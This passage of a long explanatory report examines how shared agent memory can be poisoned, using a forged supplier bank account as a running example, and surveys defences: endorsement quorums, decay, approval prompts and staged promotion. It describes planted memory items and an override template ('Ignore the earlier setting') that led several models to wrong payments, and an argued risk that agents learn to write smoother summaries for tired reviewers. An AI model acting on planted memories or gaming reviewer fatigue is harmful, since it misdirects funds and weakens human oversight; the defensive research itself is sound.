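$$P(\text{promotion}) \le \underbrace{(1-q_{\text{pre}})^{N-f}}_{\text{quorum term}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h=m-f_s}^{k-f_s} \binom{k-f_s}{h}(1-q_{\text{pan}})^{h}\,q_{\text{pan}}^{\,k-f_s-h}}_{\text{panel term}}$$

The quorum term covers items that nobody rejects. The catch rate $q_{\text{pre}}$ is the lowest probability that an honest reviewer spots the poison, and $f$ is the number of identities the attacker ever controls. Those identities supply $f$ endorsements, so the remaining $N-f$ must come from honest reviewers who all miss the poison. With a catch rate of 0.5, a quorum of 10 and three hostile identities, the term is

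$$(1-0.5)^{10-3} = 0.5^7 \approx 0.0078.$$

Each further hostile identity doubles this figure. It is 6 per cent with six hostile identities, 50 per cent with nine and 100 per cent with ten. At ten, the bound gives no protection, and the attacker can fill the quorum without fooling anyone. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that if anyone can create identities freely, $f$ has no limit. PerMIT's shared memory therefore needs the kind of identity control that Douceur called for.

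The panel term covers items that somebody rejects but a panel then clears. Here $f_s$ is the number of hostile identities that can sit on panels, and $q_{\text{pan}}$ is the catch rate of an honest panel member. The attacker supplies $f_s$ acceptances, so the panel clears the item only if at least $m-f_s$ of the $k-f_s$ honest members accept it. The sum adds the probabilities of all the ways this can happen, where $h$ is the number of honest members who accept.

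The panel term doesn't contain $N$, so a larger quorum doesn't reduce it. The table shows the bound for the main setting, with two hostile identities, one of which can sit on panels.

| Catch rate of honest reviewers | Quorum term | Panel term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 10.02% | 10.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.07% | 0.83% | 0.90% |
| 0.7 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The quality of the reviewers matters far more here than the size of the quorum. The bound covers only one attempt. A hundred attempts at 0.9 per cent each would raise the bound to about 90 per cent, so PerMIT restricts how often an identity can submit items.

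Correlated reviewers, who tend to miss the same forgeries, weaken the protection because each catch rate is the probability that a reviewer spots the poison after all the earlier ones have missed it. If half of all forgeries fool every reviewer and the other half fool none, each reviewer still catches 50 per cent, but the chance that seven in a row miss a forgery is also 50 per cent, 64 times the earlier figure of 0.0078. Calculating the bound with the average catch rate would hide this risk. Jiang and colleagues found in simulations that correlation also made panels more likely to remove good items, and they recommend drawing reviewers from different models and users.

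### Simulated and real communities

Jiang and colleagues simulated five billion promotion attempts, and none of the nine attack strategies they tried exceeded the bound. The attackers could adapt, for example by no longer showing an item to reviewers after its first rejection. But the researchers chose the simulated reviewers' catch rates in advance, so the result supports the mathematics without showing how often real reviewers would catch poisoned items.

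In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing saved each user an average of 2.36 approvals, or 38 per cent. Raising the quorum from 3 to 14 added 0.64 approvals per user and lowered the bound by a factor of 58.

The researchers then set up communities of up to 90 real agents, with no people involved. The agents worked on customer-support tasks for a telecoms company, wrote down what they learned and reviewed one another's entries. None of 12 planted attacks became community-confirmed, but with so few attempts the true success rate could still be above 20 per cent. All the reviewers in each community also used the same model, so they were likely to share blind spots.

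To measure usefulness, Jiang and colleagues gave the knowledge to new agents and scored them on tasks that the community hadn't seen. These are the average scores, out of 1, for the communities of 90:

| Model | No shared knowledge | PerMIT's reviewed knowledge | Unreviewed knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| GLM-5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

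Reviewed knowledge helped Sonnet and Kimi, while GLM-5 had little room to improve. Unreviewed knowledge gave all three models their highest scores. Sonnet's reviewed collection had 48 entries and its unreviewed one had 71, so the review process may have held back useful entries. Jiang and colleagues didn't report a statistical test of the difference in scores, and the comparison didn't measure how well either collection resisted attack. In a separate set of banking tasks, reviewed knowledge had no detectable benefit, probably because the agents could already look up what they needed.

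In a small community of 12 agents, a panel can't collect enough votes for either outcome, so a disputed item stays frozen.

### Rating the source or the item

Kamvar and colleagues preferred to rate sources rather than files because an attacker can produce an almost unlimited number of fake files. PerMIT avoids this problem by treating every new item as untrusted until it has enough endorsements. An attacker who sends a thousand forged notes therefore gains little, though reviewers may waste time on them.

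A great advantage of rating a bank account number itself, rather than its sender, is that a thief gains nothing by stealing a trusted mailbox. The supplier's good delivery record adds no endorsements to account 9920. But a genuine new account also starts with no endorsements, and it may never reach a quorum of ten if only a few of the supplier's customers share the same memory. Those customers may also have seen only the same email, in which case their endorsements together are worth no more than one.

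A source's record is more useful when a claim is new and a mistake would do little harm. If the supplier has always been right about delivery dates, the agent can reasonably plan around the next date it gives without waiting for anyone to endorse it. The record can also help the agent decide which claims should be checked first. PerMIT keeps records of its participants for a limited purpose. Publishers can lose the right to submit more items if panels remove their earlier ones, and users who repeatedly reject good items can lose the right to start disputes. A good record doesn't exempt anyone's items from review.

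## Decay, expiry and memories that have gone out of date

Endorsements and a good track record are evidence that a claim was true when somebody made it. Ten people can endorse account 4471, and the supplier can still close it a year later. Many memory systems therefore put a timer on each memory. Designers use the timer to lower the memory's place in search results, to lower the agent's confidence that the claim is still true, or to delete the memory.

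These jobs need different schedules. A note about last year's office party should drop down the search results even though it is still true. An hour-old report that a server is down may be the most relevant note in the store and also wrong. One reason to keep the record of a closed account is that it still correctly answers "which account did we pay in January?" *PACMI* (2026) points out that stale memories may remain valid as historical records.

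Some products separate the jobs. In *Zengram-Lite* (2026), a memory's importance fades with time, while its confidence changes only when something confirms or contradicts it. GitHub deletes any memory that its Copilot coding assistant hasn't used for 28 days. If a user of the VS Code editor asks the agent to forget one of these memories, the agent only downvotes it, and the user has to delete it in GitHub's settings.

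Early designs took their schedule from psychology. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, used Hermann Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve,

$$R = e^{-t/S},$$

where $R$ is the share of a memory that remains, $t$ is the time since the last recall and $S$ is the memory's strength. They wanted a companion chatbot to seem more natural, and a friend who forgets small things does seem natural. But the curve describes people's brains. Most people forget an acquaintance's birthday within weeks, and the birthday never changes. A schedule based on human recall therefore gives no estimate of how fast facts go out of date.

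### Mixing a belief toward ignorance

Nous, the Bayesian memory in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, has a rule that lowers confidence directly. If a belief has had no update for a time $\Delta t$, the probability of each value $v$ becomes

$$p_t(v) = \lambda^{\Delta t}\,p_0(v) + \left(1-\lambda^{\Delta t}\right)\frac{1}{|V|}.$$

Here $p_0(v)$ is the probability at the last update, $|V|$ is the number of candidate values, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the belief decays. Over time, the candidates' probabilities become nearly equal, which represents complete ignorance. For a half-life $h$, the weight $\lambda^{\Delta t}$ equals $2^{-\Delta t/h}$.

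Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure of 4471, the only other candidate is 9920, and the half-life is 30 days. After 30 days the old belief has a weight of one half:

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.70$$

After 90 days its weight is one eighth, and the probability is 0.55. If the agent needs a probability of 0.8 to rely on a memory, 4471 becomes tentative again after about 12 days. The benchmark tests of Nous never triggered this rule, so they provide no evidence for or against it.

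The rule has a flaw when the list of candidates is short. As 4471 falls from 0.90 to 0.55, 9920 rises from 0.10 to 0.45 without any new evidence, so a forged account number can gain credibility just because time has passed. Yet if the supplier has changed banks, its new account is probably one the agent has no record of. A better version would add the candidate "some other account" and give it all the probability the other two lose. After 30 days, 4471 would then be at 0.45 and 9920 at 0.05.

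### How long different facts last

A fact's half-life should reflect how long facts of its kind usually stay true. With the original formula and two candidates, confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.8 in about 0.415 half-lives. The half-lives in this table are only examples.

| Fact | Half-life | Time until confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A birthday | None | Never |
| A job title | 4 years | 20 months |
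| A server's status | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |

Decay is most useful for facts like a server's status. If an agent stored "API X failed" and stopped calling the service, decay would soon lower its confidence in that note, and it would try the service again.

How long an agent can rely on a memory depends as much on the stakes as on the half-life. Suppose half of all suppliers change banks within ten years, and the agent starts out 99.9 per cent sure of account 4471. After about six weeks, its confidence falls below the 99.5 per cent required to pay the $50,000 invoice.

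Published half-lives are often far shorter. *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) sorts personal facts into eleven categories, with half-lives such as 19 days for identity and relationships, 5 for finances and 4 for practical arrangements. Mullick and Tüzün set these by hand to rank search results, and they would be much too short as estimates of how long the facts stay true. On their own benchmark, removing the category-specific decay from one version of their system cut its score from 73 to 66 per cent and raised the share of stale results from 8 to 16 per cent.

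A second study, *Caching for the Future* (Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues, 2026), gives weaker support. It tests a system in which a model estimates how quickly each memory will go out of date. The system answered 37.1 per cent of 1,320 questions correctly, compared with 35.8 per cent with decay switched off. An ordinary search with one decay rate for all memories scored 37.5 per cent. Bhandari and colleagues use another measure to argue for separate rates. It is meant to reward accuracy at time intervals the system wasn't calibrated on, but the published formula gives a higher score when that accuracy is lower. Showing a language model the age of each memory, with advice on which kinds go out of date quickly, raised its accuracy from 62.7 to 67.2 per cent.

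### Validity dates and newer values

Some facts have a known end date, so they need no half-life. "Flight at 6am tomorrow" is useful only until tomorrow morning. Mullick and Tüzün's system records both when the agent learned of an event and when the event takes place. A deadline rises in the search results as it approaches and drops out once it has passed. On questions about expired arrangements, one version of the system scored 88 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for Mem0.

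A genuine notice might tell the company to use 9920 from 1 April. The agent should then keep paying 4471 until 31 March, although the record of 9920 is newer.

Most facts have no end date known in advance and stay current until a newer value replaces them. The software therefore has to recognise when two notes concern the same thing. Mullick and Tüzün give each fact a key, such as "supplier, bank account", and a new value with the same key replaces the old one. "Moved to London" replaces "lives in Istanbul", but "thinking about moving to London" does not.

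A ranking rule that uses only relevance and age can't distinguish a note that replaces an older one from a note that is simply newer. Suppose two stores hold notes with exactly the same relevance and ages, but the newer note replaces the older in one store, while the two notes are about separate matters in the other. The rule gives the same order in both stores, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

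Keys can also be so broad that they retire information that is still current. On BEAM, a benchmark built by other researchers, Mullick and Tüzün's system answered 131 of 280 questions correctly with all its lifecycle rules on and 135 with them off. In 10 of the 12 cases where the two versions disagreed about an updated fact, an overly broad key had retired the current value. A company could have the same problem if a supplier's new dollar account retired its euro account.

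Leaving replacement to a small language model is less reliable still. Hu, Shuai and Chien (2026, *Memory, Know Your Place*) checked whether Mem0's store held the current facts at 105 points in a series of conversations. Mem0 scored 0.49 out of 1 when Qwen2.5-7B made the updates. Fixed rules scored 1.00, but they received each change in a structured form that named the fact and its new value, which an agent reading email has to work out for itself.

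### The recall loop

Many systems restart a memory's timer whenever the agent retrieves it. In MemoryBank, each recall adds 1 to $S$ and resets $t$ to zero. *Generative Agents* (2023), a simulation in which language models played characters in a game, also measured recency from the last retrieval, with a half-life of just under six game days. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more flexible decay curve that starts from the last successful retrieval.

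Scoring memories by their use is reasonable for ranking, since people often need the same note again. But treating that score as a measure of confidence creates a loop in which the agent uses a claim because its score is high, and the score stays high because the agent uses the claim.

Suppose a company used MemoryBank's formula with time in months. The agent stores the forged 9920 and retrieves it for six monthly payments, which raises its strength to 7. A month after the last payment, its score is $e^{-1/7}$, or 0.87. On the day it stored 9920, the agent saved a warning that the email looked suspicious, but it never retrieved the warning when handling payment requests. The warning's score is now $e^{-7}$, or about 0.001. A rule that deletes low-scoring memories would remove the warning and keep the thief's account number.

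Copilot avoids most of this problem by storing each fact about a software project with references to the lines of code that support it, which the agent checks before using the fact. GitHub (2026) instructs the agent to refresh the memory's date only if the code still supports the fact and the fact was useful. Users' preferences have no code to check, so Copilot relies on its own judgement for those. For a supplier's bank account, the check would have to be something like a call to the supplier, not another payment.

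### What models do with stale facts

If software leaves old values in view, the model has to choose between them and the current ones. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four numbered statements at a time and told them that a higher number replaces a lower one. When the current fact appeared with three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated fact cut accuracy to 44.6 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 per cent on Qwen3-14B. In every error, the model gave the outdated value. Many outdated values matched real-world knowledge that the updates contradicted, so the models may partly have preferred what they learned in training.

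In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. When a stale note was the only information available, the models followed it 92 to 100 per cent of the time. That is hardly a mistake, because nothing in the prompt showed that the fact had changed. In a second set of tasks, the prompt also contained the current value from an authoritative source, such as a room booking from a calendar.

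| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a plain stale note | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Followed a stale note made to look current | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |
| Accuracy with both values unmarked | 49% | 43% | 37% | 41% |
| Accuracy with dates and sources added | 79% | 72% | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy with the stale value removed | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The larger models ignored a plain stale note but were the most easily misled by a false date. Averaged over the other conditions, dating the stale note later than the current value made the 8B model 56 percentage points more likely to follow it, compared with 26 points for the smallest model. A date one day later was enough. The larger models read dates more accurately, which helped when the dates were right but also made them more vulnerable to false ones.

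For the supplier's account, even a correct date favours 9920, whether or not the email was forged. Resolving the conflict before the model saw it worked best at every size, but the researchers already knew which value was stale. The payments agent doesn't know which number is stale, so it can't safely hide either one until somebody has confirmed which is correct.

### Changes that nobody mentions

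Timers and validity dates miss changes that follow from some other event. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark implies that a memory is out of date. Some remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later talks about signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. Others have an indirect effect, as when a user who cycles to work asks how to recover from a broken leg. A cycling habit might have a half-life of years, so a decay rate based on it would miss this sudden change.

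Chao and colleagues asked about each scenario in three ways. A direct question might ask whether the user still cycles to work. A misleading request assumes the old fact is still true, for example by asking for a maintenance plan for the daily ride. An ordinary request, such as one for this week's commuting plan, mentions neither the bicycle nor the injury. The table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing models they tested, with their own memory system, CUPMEM. In each pair of figures, the first is for changes to the same fact and the second is for indirect changes.

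| Type of request | Gemini 3.1 Pro | CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 92% / 69% | 91% / 89% |
| Request that assumes the old fact | 30% / 14% | 78% / 75% |
| Ordinary request | 71% / 55% | 32% / 43% |
| Overall | 55.2% | 68.0% |

Gemini often went along with requests that assumed a fact was still true, even when it could identify the fact as out of date. An employee who writes "pay the supplier at the usual account" similarly assumes that the account hasn't changed.

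The five existing memory systems in the test all ran on the older GPT-4o-mini and scored between 5 and 18 per cent overall. In LightMem, the best of the five, the outdated memory was among the three closest matches for the new information 60.5 per cent of the time, but the system marked only 3.3 per cent of those memories for an update.

When new information arrives, CUPMEM searches for every memory the information might affect, including memories on other topics, and marks each one as valid, stale, replaced or unknown. The model that answers can treat only the valid memories as current. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent, but did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests.

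The "unknown" mark would suit the supplier's account if, for example, the supplier mentioned that another company had bought the business. The message wouldn't refer to 4471, but a new owner may well change the payment details, so the agent should ask before it pays. A forger could send the same message, but that would only delay the payment, whereas a forged message with a new account number would redirect it.

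### Decay as a defence

Decay and expiry limit how long a planted memory can last before it is used, but the limit is often too long to help. In the supplier's case, the invoice falls due three weeks after the forged email, so a 28-day expiry would not remove the note in time. An attacker who knows the billing date can also send the email closer to that date, or send it again.

Expiry also removes true facts. If the supplier bills quarterly, an agent that deletes unused memories after 28 days will have lost 4471 before each invoice, and it will then have no genuine record to check a forged 9920 against. Bhandari and colleagues warn that a system could silently drop medical, financial or safety information after mislabelling it as short-lived. They recommend an explicit retention policy for such memories.

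Fading confidence can also favour whoever writes last, much as a forgetting factor makes a source's score depend on its latest behaviour. Suppose an agent is 0.90 confident that the correct account is 4471, then receives an email giving 9920, and such an email is four times as likely if the account has changed as if it hasn't. The email lowers the agent's confidence in 4471 to 0.69. If that confidence had first decayed for 90 days toward an even split between the two accounts, it would start at 0.55 and the same email would lower it to 0.23, so an attacker who waits for a quiet period needs only one email to make the agent favour 9920.

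Including "some other account" as a candidate removes most of this advantage. After the same 90 days and the same report, 9920 would be at about 5 per cent and 4471 at about 11 per cent, and nearly all the remaining probability would be on accounts the agent doesn't know. Neither probability would be high enough to justify a payment, so the agent would have to ask someone who can confirm the right account.

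## Human confirmation and what it costs

Asking a person can settle in a minute a question that decay and repetition never could, but only if the person knows the answer and the software records exactly what the person agreed to.

### What an approval should show and cover

Suppose the agent asks the finance manager, "Update the supplier's bank details?" and the manager clicks yes without seeing the new number, 9920. Nobody has approved 9920 in particular, because the same click would have covered any other number.

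PerMIT's gate shows the reviewer the exact characters, their source and the user's original instruction. Jiang and colleagues also separate what the software recorded from what the source supplied. The software recorded that the value came from a tool, so the gate presents that as fact. An attacker could have written the sender's name, so the gate shows it in a separate area, marked as unverified.

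A good approval prompt also states the consequence, such as "This sends $50,000 to an account the company has never paid." *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested several approval prompts on human reviewers. Showing reviewers the evidence accounted for most of the drop in unsafe approvals. Turning that evidence into a stated consequence was associated with a further drop and faster decisions, though the size of that effect was very uncertain. A summary can sound confident and still be wrong, so each statement in it should link to its evidence, and the summary should show where evidence is missing.

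Louck's approvals work only once, while PerMIT lets the agent reuse an approval for the same value and tool. With reuse, the agent asks fewer questions, but there is more room for misuse. If the manager approves 9920 for a $100 refund and separately approves $50,000 for another supplier, the agent may combine the two approvals and send $50,000 to 9920, a payment that nobody reviewed.

When a manager clicks "approve", the click may mean "I authorise this payment" or "I know this is the supplier's account". If the software stores it as both, a manager who approved a payment in a hurry is recorded as having confirmed the account number. The store should therefore record the authorisation, with its invoice, amount and date, separately from the factual claim, with a note of how the person knows it.

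### An experiment on protection and cost

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured what confirmation achieves and how often it interrupts the user. Six models each played an office assistant that kept track of payout accounts, billing contacts and report recipients for twenty invented companies. In each run of 60 sessions, the user stated 20 details, and another 15 genuine details appeared only in outside documents, such as a supplier's email. The documents also contained 30 planted items per run, so five runs gave 150 per model. Some planted items contradicted the user, some filled a gap the user had left, and some told the assistant to copy material to an outside address. For each item, a request that depended on it came 1 to 40 sessions later.

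Motwani ran every model under three conditions:

- **No defence.** The memory kept no record of sources.
- **Labels.** The software marked each memory as trusted or untrusted and showed the mark to the model, but enforced nothing. Untrusted memories expired after 20 sessions.
- **Enforcement.** The software also kept trusted and untrusted memories apart and stopped untrusted ones from starting an action. If an action needed an untrusted value, the software asked the user to confirm it, and a confirmed value then counted as the user's own statement.

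A simulated user approved every correct value and one in ten planted values. The table gives the share of planted items that the model saved and the share that later caused a wrong action.

| Model | Saved | No defence | Labels | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43% | 28% | 15% | 0% |
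| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Without a defence, most of the difference between models came from what they chose to save. The cautious models also left out genuine facts. Of eight genuine payout accounts in outside documents, Luna saved none and Haiku saved three.

Whether labels kept a model from using untrusted memories depended on the model. When an action was due and only untrusted memories were available, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used one in 566 cases. Luna did so in 19 of 196 cases, Terra in 145 of 214 and Llama in 347 of 349. When both a trusted and an untrusted memory were available and a model used one of them, it used the trusted one in all 990 cases. Untrusted memories are therefore a greater risk for a new supplier with no account on file than for one with a trusted record such as 4471.

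Under enforcement, attacks succeeded only when the simulated user approved them. When the user never approved a planted value, the attack success rate was zero for every model. When the user approved half of them, the rate was 15 per cent for Llama and 4 per cent for Terra. It stayed at zero for Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku because they never proposed an untrusted value for the user to approve. Careless approval is therefore most dangerous when the model also proposes untrusted values. A company can't rely on its model not to do so, since an update may change how the model treats labels.

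### One question for each outside fact

Motwani then removed the planted items to measure how much the defence hinders ordinary use. The first three columns of figures show how many requests the agent completed correctly without involving the user, and the last three show what happened to the rest under enforcement.

| Model | No defence | Labels | Enforcement | User confirmed a value | Agent asked despite having the value | Value missing |
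|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 86% | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 12% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 82% | 86% | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 90% | 86% | 6% | 2% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 70% | 86% | 0% | 13% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 9% | 5% |

All six models reached 86 per cent under enforcement because of how Motwani built the test. Each of the 15 genuine outside facts cost one exchange with the user, the first time an action depended on it. There were 105 requests, and

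$$\frac{15}{105} \approx 14\%.$$

After that exchange, the agent didn't need to ask again. The number of questions to the user grows with the number of outside facts, not the number of requests. If 1,000 requests had relied on the same 15 facts, the agent would have involved the user in only 1.5 per cent of the requests. But the facts in this test never changed, and in a real company the agent would have to ask again after each genuine change of account.

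### Why agents repeated their questions

Labels without enforcement cost the careful models more than full enforcement did. Gemini, for example, completed only 70 per cent of requests unaided. The cause was merging:

1. The agent has a genuine account number from an email. It sees the untrusted label and asks the manager, who confirms the number.
2. At the next consolidation, the software merges the manager's answer with the note from the email. The merged memory takes the lower trust level and the earlier expiry date.
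3. When the next invoice arrives, the agent sees an untrusted number and asks again.

Under this condition, 80 of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user concerned a detail the user had already supplied, as did 55 of Sonnet's 130 and 54 of Haiku's 129. Llama had no such exchanges because it never asked the user anything.

The lowest-trust rule is right for a chain, in which each step depends on the one before, but not for two separate sources of the same claim. An untrusted email that agrees with the manager shouldn't make the manager less credible. The enforced version avoided this by keeping the two records apart, which also protects the user's statements during an attack. When planted notes were present, Sonnet found that the detail it needed was missing in 12 per cent of requests with labels alone, compared with 2 per cent under enforcement.

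Expiry removed genuine facts along with planted ones. Without a defence, the right value was never missing for Sonnet, Gemini or Llama, but under enforcement it was missing in 2, 1 and 4 per cent of requests respectively. Confirming a value stopped it from expiring, which preserved some facts.

These results have several limits. The planted texts were fixed templates, about half of them as blunt as "Ignore the earlier setting", so a determined attacker would probably do better against the first two conditions. The software looked up memories by exact topic, which real systems seldom do. It also labelled as untrusted everything the agent wrote in a session after reading an outside document, which raised the number of questions by an unknown amount. The most generous assumption was that the user always knew the right answer and gave it at once.

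### How carefully people approve

Browser warnings provide evidence of how people respond in practice. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 7 to 23 per cent of the malware and phishing warnings, nearly all of which were correct. Warnings about a site's security certificate are more often false alarms, and users clicked through 33 per cent of those in Firefox and 70 per cent in Chrome.

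Error rates like these matter for the $50,000 invoice. Suppose 95 per cent of notices about a new account are genuine, and the manager approves all of those and a share $f$ of the forgeries. The probability that an approved notice is genuine is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.05f}.$$

| Share of forgeries approved | Probability that an approved notice is genuine |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.48% |
| 23% | 98.8% |
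| 70% | 96.4% |

The threshold for the invoice is 99.50 per cent, so even Motwani's default user falls just short. To reach it, the manager would have to catch more than nine in ten forgeries.

Users paid less attention to frequent warnings. Chrome users clicked through the most common certificate error 82 per cent of the time and the rarer expired-certificate warning 57 per cent. About half of those click-throughs came within 1.7 seconds for the common error and 2.7 seconds for the expired certificate. Adding a click didn't seem to help, since Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to dismiss and users still dismissed them more often than Firefox's, which took one. Hardly anyone opened the explanations behind links, so the words "from an unconfirmed outside email" belong in the main text of a prompt. Reeder, Felt, Consolvo and colleagues (2018), in *An Experience Sampling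 Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, note that better-designed warnings had persuaded more people to heed them, although many probably still didn't understand them.

People may find it harder to take agents' approval requests seriously than browser warnings, because most of the actions are harmless and clicking yes by habit nearly always works out. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose over time by 9.1 percentage points for the agent Copilot and by 3.8 for Devin. Among reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, 65 per cent had become more lenient. They also put less effort into comments, which suggests habit more than well-founded trust. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up reviewing the information because of fatigue,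 time pressure or overload.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge. A memory system therefore shouldn't treat repeated approvals as growing evidence. A user may quickly approve six payments to 9920 without ever checking the number.

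Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this can become a feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, developers treat approval as success, and training then makes the agent's summaries smoother still. Theirs is a position paper, and they present the loop as a risk, not as something they measured. Several of their remedies would suit the supplier's invoice:

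- Ask the manager which account the supplier uses before showing 9920, since people tend to agree with a suggestion they have already seen.
- Show 4471 and 9920 side by side, so that the manager has to choose between them.
- Group related requests, so that the manager reviews them together.
- Occasionally insert a fake change of account, which the software would never pay, and see whether the manager catches it.

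The last remedy would let a company estimate $f$ instead of guessing it. To be 95 per cent confident that a manager misses fewer than 9.5 per cent of forgeries, the company would need to see the manager catch about 31 fakes in a row. Checking each fake uses some of the attention that the test is meant to measure, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

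### When to ask

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. It contrasts a system that sends a person five requests a day with one that sends five hundred, where the person is likely to approve a malicious request late in the queue. The results come from modelling, not from tests on people. One way to reduce the number of requests is to confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed environment in which its actions can do little harm. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that this cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 per cent. An "always allow" button also cuts prompts, but it lets the agent do more unseen. Neither method is much use for a bank transfer, which has to take effect outside the sandbox.

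An agent can also look for the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several agents that share one person. Each agent can search its records, ask, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose an agent has no other work, has already asked, and finds the person unavailable. After $k$ failed searches, another is worthwhile only if

$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c.$$

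Here $q(k)$ is the chance that the next search succeeds, $\eta$ is the cost of the person's time, $w$ is the cost of each period of delay, $a$ is the chance that the person is available in any period, and $c$ is the cost of a search. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records hold the answer, so $q(k)$ falls until the agent should wait instead of searching.

An agent with other work to do may be better off asking sooner, because the person can answer while it works. Our agent has three weeks before the invoice falls due, so it should raise the question when the email arrives. The manager then doesn't have to decide on the day of payment, and the agent can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In 864 simulated cases, the researchers' method of coordinating questions cost 18 to 31 per cent less on average than three standard rules for when to ask.

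In the model, every answer and every successful search is assumed to be correct, and an attacker would exploit that assumption. If the agent searched the inbox for the supplier's new account, it would immediately find the forged email, and the search would count as successful. To check a disputed claim, the agent should search only records that the email could not have influenced.

### Checking a source or asking the user

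In *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, Li, Yao and Zheng (2026) distinguish changing facts about the world, which an outside source can settle, from the user's intentions, which only the user can settle. They gave four models 70 situations and asked each model to choose whether to save a piece of information, use it once, verify it or ask the user.

Depending on the model and prompt, the models recognised 67 to 100 per cent of the cases that called for verification, but only 0 to 75 per cent of those that called for asking the user. They recognised verification cases more often in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, but only three of the differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and none of those involved Claude. The test had only 18 cases of the first kind and 12 of the second. In a version with tools instead of labels, and a different prompt, Gemma saved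 the information in 41 of the 70 cases and never asked the user. Software that needs a user's confirmation should therefore always require it rather than let the model decide whether to ask.

Under this division, the supplier's account number falls under verification, because the finance manager decides whether to pay but has no special knowledge of where the supplier banks.

### When the person checks the same email

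Suppose the agent asks the manager for the supplier's account number. The manager searches the inbox, finds the forged email, and carefully copies its number, 9920. Under Motwani's rules, the number is now a user statement, so it outranks every outside source and never expires. The manager's answer has raised the forger's number from the lowest trust level to the highest. Motwani acknowledges this possibility but didn't simulate it.

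A manager who checks a number against the email will approve any forgery in it, however carefully they compare the digits, because their answer only repeats the email and adds no evidence. PerMIT solves part of this problem by treating text that the user pastes as untrusted, but it treats the same digits as trusted if the user types them. Software can't detect what the manager was looking at, but when a typed number matches an unconfirmed outside note, it can prompt the manager to say how they know it and store the reply in the source label. If the manager replied "I read it in the email," 9920 would stay tentative.

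A better check uses a route that the email's sender doesn't control. The right one depends on the question:

| Question | Who or what can settle it | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Which account does the company have on record? | The supplier register | Somebody updated it from the forged email |
| Has the supplier moved to 9920? | The supplier, on a phone number the company already had | An attacker planted the phone number earlier |
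| May the company pay 9920? | The finance manager | The manager approves without looking |

A registry lookup is better than asking the manager when someone keeps the registry up to date and maintains it independently of the message. It doesn't take up the manager's attention, so the agent can repeat it before every payment. But it is weak evidence about a change the supplier has only just announced, because the registry would still show 4471 whether the email was genuine or forged.

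When an email gives a new account number for a supplier, it is better to confirm it by calling the supplier, who knows the correct number. The caller should ask the supplier to read out the number, because a question like "Is it 9920?" invites a quick yes. The phone number must come from a record older than the email, and that record needs as much protection as the account number. Otherwise an attacker can email a false phone number for the supplier's accounts department and, a month later, a false account number.

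## Staged promotion and the check before acting

A phone call to the supplier may take days to arrange. Until then, the agent has to keep 9920 on file without paying into it, and after the call it has to record that the number's status has changed. A memory system can do both by giving every claim a state and defining which events move it to the next state.

### From a draft to a payment

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, take this idea from databases, where a program can prepare a change in a transaction and keep it hidden from others until it commits the change. In their system, a claim moves through five states:

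| State | What it means |
|---|---|
| Raw | The system has recorded an observation, such as an email |
| Tentative | An agent has drafted a claim from it, normally hidden from other agents |
| Validated | The draft has passed the checks |
| Committed | Agents can treat the claim as a belief |
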